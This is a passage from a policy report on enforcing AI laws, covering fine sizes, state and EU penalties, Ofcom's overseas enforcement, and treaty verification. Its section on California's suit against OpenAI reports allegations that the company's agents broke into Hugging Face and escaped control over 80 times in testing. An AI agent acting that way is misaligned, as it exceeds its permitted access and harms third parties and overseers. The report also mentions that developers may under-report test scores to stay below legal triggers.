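| Staff turnover | Departures in a year divided by average staff, with the share going to developers | Some movement brings in new knowledge |

The third measure needs particular care in the EU, because the AI Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's prior approval. A low figure might therefore reflect weak powers as well as a lack of staff.

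An authority should also publish how many of the developers' important claims it has checked for itself. In November 2026, civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' reports of their computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. If the AI Office doubled its staff but still checked almost none of the important claims itself, most of the new staff would be processing paperwork.

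## Setting penalties that change behaviour

When a regulator proves that a developer broke a rule, the penalty has to be large enough that the developer would have done better to obey. Economists usually analyse this with the model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which covers every kind of violation from robbery to tax evasion. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more by doing so than by using their time and money in other ways.

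### When breaking a rule pays

An offender who cares only about the average result does better by obeying when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and G is the gain from breaking the rule. At a 1% chance, the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a safety test it promised to run. If the authority penalises one such breach in a hundred, skipping the test pays unless the fine is above $200 million. If it penalises half of them, a fine of just over $4 million is enough.

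In this formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the chance mattered more, though no prominent theory explained why. Criminologists have since generally found that the chance matters more for ordinary crime. People give little weight to a punishment years away, and many don't know what the sentence would be. In the attack-for-hire market, longer sentences did not lead to larger falls in attacks.

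Most of that evidence concerns individuals, and it may not hold for companies. A large developer has lawyers who can estimate both the chance and the size of a fine, so the size should influence it more than it would a teenager. But shareholders pay the fine, not the managers who decided to break the rule, and those managers may have left by then. Even a fine that is certain to be imposed won't deter a company if it is small enough to treat as a cost of doing business.

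### Maximum fines in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to recover it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026)). The EU AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (the European Commission's *Article 101*).

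The table applies these limits to a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that the state penalties cover, and to one with $20 billion. It converts euros to dollars at about $1.18 per euro.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
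| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% or €15 million | about 3.5% ($17.7 million) | 3% ($600 million) |

The smaller developer earns $1 million in less than a day. Suppose it could make an extra $10 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised. A single fine under either state law couldn't deter it, even if the state caught every breach. The EU's maximum fine could, but only if the developer had more than about a 56% chance of having to pay it.

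Both states originally planned larger fines. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York also lowered its limits, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the resulting stakes "modest" and reports that the governor had pressed for lower penalties.

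It is reasonable to be cautious about raising the penalties again, because both laws penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. A much larger fine would give the developer a reason to promise less, so legislators who raised the penalties would also need to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

The state penalties also give developers a reason to hide a breach. Suppose a developer in New York breaks its framework and this causes an incident it must report. Assuming maximum fines, it pays $1 million if it reports the incident. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it pays $1 million for the breach and $3 million for failing to report, which is a second violation. Silence is therefore cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 25%. In California, where the second violation also costs at most $1 million, the threshold is 50%. A state could remove this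 incentive by reducing the fine for developers that report promptly and raising it for those that conceal a breach.

The EU law deals with concealment more directly. The maximum fine for misleading the Commission or refusing it access to a model is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. Refusing an information request is alone enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

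### Orders that stop the conduct

An order can require a developer to change its behaviour, while a fine leaves that decision to the developer. The EU can request that a provider correct a breach or withdraw a model, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*. These requests work as orders because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

Losing a market can cost a developer far more than a fine. If the developer with $500 million in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it $100 million, more than five times the maximum fine. But exclusion also hurts the developer's customers, so a regulator will hesitate to use it for a small breach. Exclusion also doesn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

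New York has a similar prohibition with a much smaller penalty. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large company could afford that indefinitely, although a court order to stop operating would be a stronger deterrent.

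In the United States, an authority usually has to ask a court for such an order, called an injunction. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep increasing the penalty until it complies.

Authorities can also pursue managers personally, since shareholders bear the cost of fines on the company. Florida has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A manager who could lose their own money or career has a stronger reason to listen to the safety team. The threat is weaker if the company covers the manager's costs, and it may discourage managers from putting their concerns in writing. A law can reduce both problems by requiring one named executive to sign off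 each release and banning the company from paying that person's fine.

### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with the mildest measure and escalate only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators should use it most often. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to comply.

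Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies will respond to it, especially if they know that penalties will follow if they don't. Punishing a company that already meant to comply may turn it into an opponent. But mild sanctions work only if the severe ones are credible. A regulator that can only write letters or shut a company down will mostly write letters, because companies know it would rarely shut one down.

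The EU's rules on general-purpose models fit this approach fairly well. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission requests any measure. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account commitments the provider has made.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also taken several steps with OpenAI. In September 2025 he wrote to the company about inappropriate interactions between its products and children, the California Attorney General reports. That month he said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman about the safety of children who use ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he opened an investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The two disputes show how quickly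 an authority can move from questions to court when it thinks a company is withholding information, although they concern different harms and so aren't a single escalation.

Escalating penalties step by step is risky when a breach could cause irreversible harm. If one failure could help someone release a pathogen, the regulator should begin with an order to stop rather than wait to see whether an informal letter works. Even for lesser harms, each step needs a deadline, because five steps of six months each would take two and a half years.

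### Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement

The largest payment by an AI developer in this section was made under copyright law, which predates modern AI by decades. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, writers sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries to train its Claude models. The first judge, William Alsup, ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation.

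The settlement was so large because copyright law sets damages for each work. An owner can claim between $200 and $150,000 per work without proving their losses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, for which Anthropic will pay about $3,000 each before legal costs. The total would have been about $362 million at $750 per work, the most common award, and $72 billion at $150,000 per work. Losing at trial was therefore a frightening prospect, even if the worst outcome was unlikely.

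Becker's condition suggests that this settlement could deter other developers from piracy. If buying and scanning a book costs $30, a payment of $3,000 is 100 times as much, so piracy costs more on average when the chance of having to pay is above 1%. But downloading a whole library at once also saves time, which may be worth much more than the price of the books to a developer racing its competitors. The settlement also left out many pirated books because the copyright owners had not registered them in time.

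Anthropic did not have to withdraw its models. The owners gave up their claims over past copying of the listed works, but kept any claims about what Claude produces and about Anthropic's later conduct. Owners could also decline the settlement and sue separately, and 100 authors and publishers have done so, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Payment has been slow. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, almost a year after the agreement. Three notices of appeal followed in August, two from law firms that wanted a share of the lawyers' fees and one from a writer who objected to the excluded books and the size of the payments. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date of the first payments, covering about 70% of each award. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

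Few AI harms would be as easy to convert into a sum of money. The victims in this case were listed, and the law already set damages for each work. If a developer misleads the public about its safety tests, there is no list of the people affected and no fixed sum for each of them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights the whole community shares.

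California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

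OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. Six days after filing, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved.

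California wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money, surrender any resulting profits, and each pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If each of a million misled customers counts as one, they would owe $5 billion. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to stop the alleged practices may well matter more than a penalty near the lower figure.

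The suit shows why general laws are useful when a specific one is too narrow. California officials had said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but the Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. The disadvantage is that a court must first decide whether careless AI testing can be a public nuisance, which is uncertain and can take years. California local governments began suing lead paint makers in 2000, eventually relying on public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

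### Victims' lawsuits and insurance

The RAISE Act does not let victims sue under it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A lawsuit can have an effect well before any verdict. OpenAI took steps to protect young users after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bonta found these steps and his talk with Altman encouraging in 2025.

Victims' lawsuits also supplement a small regulator, because victims find the cases and their lawyers pursue them. But a victim usually has to prove that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused the harm. That is hard when the evidence is in the developer's records, or when a criminal used a model that nobody can identify. Legislators can make it easier by requiring developers to preserve records, or by having courts presume fault if a developer skipped a test the law required.

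A government could also require developers to insure themselves against such claims. An insurer would have a financial reason to check a developer's safeguards. Suppose good safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected yearly cost falls from $10 million to $5 million, so it can charge up to $5 million less. The developer then benefits from the safeguards every year, even if no regulator inspects them.

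Insurance works best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have little past data on a new kind of model, and they may exclude the worst outcomes from the policy. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, unless the developer still has to pay part of each loss.

### Where penalties fail

Some offenders can't pay a large fine. A person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it for fraud may have spent or hidden the proceeds. If they have only $10,000, a larger fine has no more effect than a fine of $10,000. Prison is still a threat if the police can find the offender. Otherwise the authority has to work through companies the offender depends on, such as a bank or a hosting provider.

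A large company can also be unable to pay for the harm it causes, if the harm is great enough. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Some plausible disasters would be far worse. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $20 million on removing the risk. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy, so for harms this large the law has to penalise unsafe conduct before anything goes wrong.

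Appeals can delay a penalty until the product it concerns is off the market. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine on a general-purpose model provider, and Ireland's largely uncollected data protection fines show how long companies can put off paying. If a developer earns 15% a year on its money, a fine it pays four years late costs it 57% as much in today's terms (1 / 1.15^4). Charging interest at a commercial rate would remove that advantage. A court can also make the company deposit the fine while it appeals, as long as the company gets the money back if it wins.

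The hardest companies to deter are those that believe a short delay would lose them the lead. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days' revenue, whatever the company's size. A developer that expects a competitor to overtake it within weeks might pay that willingly, and doubling the fine to 6% would raise it to only 22 days' revenue. An authority can do more by taking away what the developer gained. If a company releases a model before completing the required tests, the authority can suspend sales until the tests are finished, then extend the suspension by at least the time the company saved by skipping them.

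## Enforcing against developers and services abroad

A fine or a suspension works only if the authority has some leverage over the company, and most countries have no frontier developer within their borders. Their laws can still cover foreign developers but, as Goldsmith pointed out in 1998, a country has much broader power to make rules for conduct abroad than to enforce them there.

To collect a fine from a company in Delaware, for example, a British authority has to find assets the company owns in Britain or persuade a court in another country where the company has assets to enforce the fine. Courts often enforce ordinary commercial judgments from abroad but are much less willing to enforce another state's fines. This has been a significant obstacle to Britain's attempts to fine foreign websites.

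### What happened to Britain's online safety fines

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites and apps to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography, among other duties. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) explains that the Act covers many American services with no physical presence in the country. Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) cites a government estimate that 100,000 providers worldwide would fall under the Act, only 25,000 of them British. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue.

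By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the money. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's group director for online safety to a House of Lords committee. Some reports said companies had paid two of eleven fines, but eleven is the number of providers.

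Some of the unpaid fines may not have been overdue. In March, when Ofcom had fined only five providers, one had paid, one was appealing and the others were still within the deadline, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026). Ofcom could therefore eventually collect a larger share than it has so far.

The sites' conduct matters more than the amount they paid. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes on a parliamentary hearing of 20 October. According to that report, four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. The report doesn't account for the rest, but at least one provider complied. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined a pornography provider £730,000 and that the site had introduced age checks.

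A site that blocks British users may never pay its fine, but it has stopped showing its content to British children, except those who disguise their location. Ofcom did much better by that measure than by fines collected.

The fined providers are also unusual because Ofcom's early enforcement concentrated on small, risky services, the vast majority of them overseas, as Griffiths explains. Large companies usually have assets in Britain that a court can seize, and they behave differently. X sent its first quarterly report on hate and terror content in October, according to an update from Ofcom (2026). Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data in court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Ofcom can reach such companies easily, but fighting them is expensive. Its chair told MPs that its head of legal was one of two lawyers in court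 against 50 from the same three companies, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Ofcom has confirmed that it sent 197 formal information notices to businesses with US addresses, and almost all complied, according to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026). Davidson wants to stop Ofcom from sending them, so his office has a reason to stress the pressure on companies. Answering a notice is also easier than redesigning a website. Even so, counting only fines would leave out most of the companies that cooperated.

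### Blocking a site or cutting off its income

When a foreign site ignores a fine, Ofcom can ask a British court for a "business disruption measure." The order applies to other companies, such as internet providers that can block the site or payment firms that can stop serving it. Those companies are in Britain or do business there, so no foreign court has to agree.

Griffiths lists several gaps in this power:

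- Ofcom has to show that the site is still breaking the law. It can't get an order against a site that has blocked British users but could easily let them back in.
- It can't get an order just because a company hasn't paid.
- An urgent interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one.
- The law does not expressly say that one order can be extended to copies of a site at new addresses without returning to court.

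He also suggests letting Ofcom itself require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases, because even an improved court process would be slow.

The case for an order over non-payment is strong, because a company can contest the fine before it falls due. An order against a site that is no longer breaking the law is harder to justify. Smith, who writes about internet law and has long criticised the Act's design, argues that people must be able to predict what a law requires, and that this predictability protects users' freedom of expression as well as companies. A regulator that could block sites on suspicion would sometimes cut people off from lawful material.

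### The 4chan case

4chan is an American discussion forum where users post images and comments. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of illegal content. 4chan didn't provide them, and Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to check users' ages, according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

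4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington on 27 August 2025. According to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025), they in effect asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech.

On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield." American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. The forums said this exception applied, but the judge found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not a business.

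Ofcom won, but the opinion suggests that its fines would be hard to collect. The forums have no presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce them. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, reproduces the relevant passages in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The judge noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and cited a 1995 decision that refused to enforce a British judgment. He added that they don't necessarily have to enforce a foreign penalty even if it is compatible with the Constitution. He did not decide whether Ofcom's fines fall into either group.

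*And finally… spin your wheels*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that Ofcom has since repeated its demand for the £520,000 and that Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. Ofcom could still try to have the forum blocked in Britain, but Byrne writes that 4chan has already taken that into account and is willing to accept it.

### American bills to resist foreign orders

Two bills in Congress would turn the judge's remarks into law. The GRANITE Act would forbid American courts to enforce any judgment, fine or order based on a "foreign censorship law." NetChoice, a technology industry group that supports the bill, says the term covers laws that target expression for its content, compel disclosures that chill speech, or would otherwise conflict with the First Amendment. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* says the bill is modeled on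 a 2010 statute, passed unanimously, that did the same for foreign libel judgments. The HOMEFRONT Act, which Davidson introduced on 8 September 2026, would also bar extradition and stop US agencies from helping foreign investigators.

Both bills go beyond defence because they would let Americans sue the foreign regulator, which Judge Contreras held they can't do now. Wyoming's version sets damages of at least $1 million per violation, but ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) points out that a state can't override the federal immunity of foreign governments. Supporters therefore want a federal law.

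Other proposals put pressure on officials and companies. The No Censors on our Shores Act would bar or deport foreign officials who censor Americans. It has been through committee, but Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* (2025) shows no vote by the full House. Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials enforcing censorship* (2026) reports that in February 2026 prominent Republicans were considering a law to stop American social media platforms from obeying EU orders that affect users in the United States. Such a law could leave a company unable to obey both governments.

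The bills target rules on speech, but an AI developer might try to use them. It could argue that a European rule about what a chatbot may tell people targets expression, or that a demand for its safety documents compels disclosure. A duty to protect model weights from theft would be much harder to call censorship. An American statute also cannot stop an Irish court from seizing money in a Dublin bank account.

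### How far frontier developers resemble 4chan

A developer that sells to European businesses is much more like Meta than 4chan, because it needs contracts, support staff and a way to collect payments in Europe. The EU AI Act also requires a general-purpose model provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers its model there. The AI Office can send its questions to the representative, so the developer can't easily claim it never received them.

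An anonymous host of an open-weight model is harder to enforce against than 4chan, which has a registered company, a known website and a lawyer who responds. Someone who posts a model file under a false name may have no revenue, and if a court blocks one address, others can post the same file elsewhere. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

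Some developers fall between these extremes: they have a name and a product but don't accept a country's authority. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its use of personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek's published models remained available to download.

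Blocking also achieves less against some AI harms than it does against pornography. If 4chan shuts out British users, the harm to British children largely ends, but a criminal in another country can still use a model withheld from Britain to attack a British hospital. For harms that cross borders, an authority has to change the model or the developer's conduct everywhere.

### Using market access as leverage

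A country with no power over a developer's headquarters can still set conditions for selling to its people. The developer will usually meet them if it earns more from that market than it spends on compliance. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer that makes $200 million a year in the EU will stay, but it will probably leave a country where it makes $5 million. If ten such countries adopted the same rules, the developer would have to do the work only once to keep $50 million a year, so it would have a reason to comply.

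Companies have responded to such conditions by changing their services, delaying launches or blocking users. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service within a month, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 when the Irish data protection authority said it hadn't received enough information, and launched it in July with more privacy controls. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in 2025 in a dispute over age verification.

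In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new image-interpreting models in the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. It then published the models' weights under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. The licence discouraged European businesses from using the models, but it couldn't stop anyone from downloading a copy.

These cases are well known and mostly about personal data, so they can't show how often each response occurs, but they suggest that leverage works best when the demand is specific and the company can meet it quickly.

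Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of a dispute over whether one market's rules change an AI model for everyone. One side argues that companies rebuilt the systems that handle personal data to comply with the GDPR, and keeping a weaker version for other countries made little sense, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documents. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be expensive.

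Both can be right, because they concern different duties. A developer can easily limit a disclosure to Europe. But if a test required by a European rule reveals a dangerous ability, the developer will probably fix the one model it sells to everybody. Legislators who want influence beyond their borders should therefore focus on duties that affect training, testing and security.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

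Schwab and colleagues examined what governments without a frontier developer have done to regulate AI. They mapped provisions adopted or published by 30 July 2026 in nineteen countries and the EU, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They looked for four things: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with some way to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents.

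Sixteen of the twenty governments had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and just 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI.

Most of the duties fall on companies that use AI, such as banks and platforms. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so an authority usually has to wait until someone misuses a system before acting. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

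The study is a working paper, and its count of provisions gives strong and weak duties equal weight. The study also leaves out defence and court decisions. Its overall finding is still fairly clear because it counts provisions in written texts, which others can check.

Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers have little to gain from trying to constrain frontier developers and should govern how people use models instead. A government can enforce rules more easily against a local bank than a foreign developer, because the bank has premises and staff in the country and could lose its licence. But a bank can't inspect how a developer trained its model. A government could partly address this by forbidding its own agencies, banks and hospitals to buy a model unless the developer has submitted specified test results. The duty would fall on local buyers,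 so the country could enforce it without a foreign court, and the developer would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

### International agreements and how to verify them

International agreements could in principle cover developers that no single market's rules can reach. Several exist, but they require little of frontier developers. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but they accepted no specific duties. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code for developers. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance.

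The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it lets each country choose how to deal with private companies and exempts activities that protect national security. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, five of them in Latin America, according to Schwab and colleagues. Neither China nor any African country was among them.

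A treaty that limited the training of dangerous models would require each country to declare its large data centres and let inspectors confirm how many chips each contained. The New START nuclear treaty provides a precedent, since it allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. But a missile has an obvious purpose, while the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an ordinary chatbot, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips had computed.

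In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's records of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same result. Suppose a developer divides its records into 1,000 equal stretches and falsifies 5% of them. Inspectors who reran 59 stretches would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^59), and would repeat about 6% of the computation.

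The method can't detect training on chips that nobody declared. To find those chips, governments would need sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use and protection for whistleblowers. Because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, the treaty would also have to cover ever smaller sites, or its protection would be temporary.

The United States and China also want different things from a limit. China has perhaps 9% of the world's AI computing power, based on the smuggling estimates discussed earlier, and a freeze at current levels would make that disadvantage permanent. An equal limit would require the United States to give up most of its lead. American export controls make the problem worse, because China could reasonably suspect that a scheme for counting its chips was another way to restrict its access to them. Each government would also worry that the other's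 inspectors would steal model weights or learn about military projects.

Schwab and colleagues cite a similarly gloomy assessment from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, which argues that private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. The institute expects serious coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Schwab and colleagues also cite a more hopeful prediction that voluntary commitments will gradually become common tests and standards that buyers require.

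Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill the gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees on which AI abilities to prohibit. The United States and China could also start by promising to warn each other promptly when AI agents from one country break into computers in the other. This promise would need almost no inspection. The victim would often discover the intrusion anyway, as Hugging Face did, so each government would soon learn whether the other was keeping its word.

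## Writing rules that stay current

Rules based on what AI can do at the time of drafting go out of date much faster than, for example, a duty to report serious incidents. Legislators have several ways to keep capability-based rules current, but each can fail.

### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards what the duty required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to follow and apply, because companies and judges have to work out the answers case by case. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

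If a detailed rule costs €2 million more to write than a standard but saves €50,000 in legal work each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 40 uses. A speed limit reaches 40 uses within hours, but ten frontier developers that each apply a rule twice a year would take two years, and the rule may be obsolete by then. On cost alone, standards therefore suit frontier developers better than they suit the thousands of employers that screen job applicants with software.

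The EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated images shows how specific and general rules hold up as technology changes. Suppose the Act had only required developers to attach a record of the image's origin to the file. A screenshot doesn't copy that record, so developers could comply while unmarked images spread. The Act instead requires marking that is effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible. That wording can cover methods nobody has invented yet, but a small developer can't tell from it whether its watermark is good enough. Early decisions about what counts as effective may also become a fixed rule that nobody reviews.

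### Putting the detail in a code of practice

A legislature can set duties in a statute and leave the details to a code that is easier to revise. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI, one of the signatories, combines attached records with a hidden watermark.

The code for general-purpose models covers harder questions, such as how a developer should assess systemic risks. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in autumn 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society. After three drafts, the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

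OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

Signing the code doesn't change a developer's legal duties. A signatory can show that it complies with the law by following the code, and the Commission focuses on checking that it does so. A developer that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. Meta, which refused to sign, must still comply with the law but hasn't promised to use particular methods.

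The weakness of this approach is that the companies a code is meant to restrain help write it, and can decline to sign if they dislike the result. A code can also become outdated as easily as a statute if nobody revises it. Two signs of this would be developers changing their safety methods several times while the code stays the same, and a regulator treating a signature as proof of compliance.

### Adjustable thresholds, triggers and expiry dates

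The AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. California's SB 53 is less flexible. A state department reviews the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

A power to amend is useful only if the regulator uses it. Lowering a threshold brings more companies under the rule, and they will object, while raising it invites accusations of leniency, so the easiest course is to do nothing. Legislators can make neglect visible by requiring the regulator to explain each year why it left the threshold unchanged.

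A trigger law goes further, because legislators decide now what will happen if a capability or harm appears later. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* gives the example of extra unemployment benefits that start automatically if job losses mount. It also proposes sliding scales, such as tightening limits on who can use biological research models as the models improve. Legislators could act before they knew how AI would develop, and developers would know what to expect.

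OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already make voluntary commitments of this kind. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make that help hard to obtain. Skladany considers these commitments insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide how much safety is enough.

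The trigger is hard to measure. A developer that runs its own test has a reason to report a low score, and tests can soon go out of date, as METR's did. A trigger based on harm avoids these problems but comes late, and people will argue about the cause, such as whether AI or a recession raised unemployment. Someone other than the developer should run the test, and the law should set a date by which the duty begins even if the trigger hasn't been met. If several developers keep scoring just below the line, the regulator should suspect a problem with the test.

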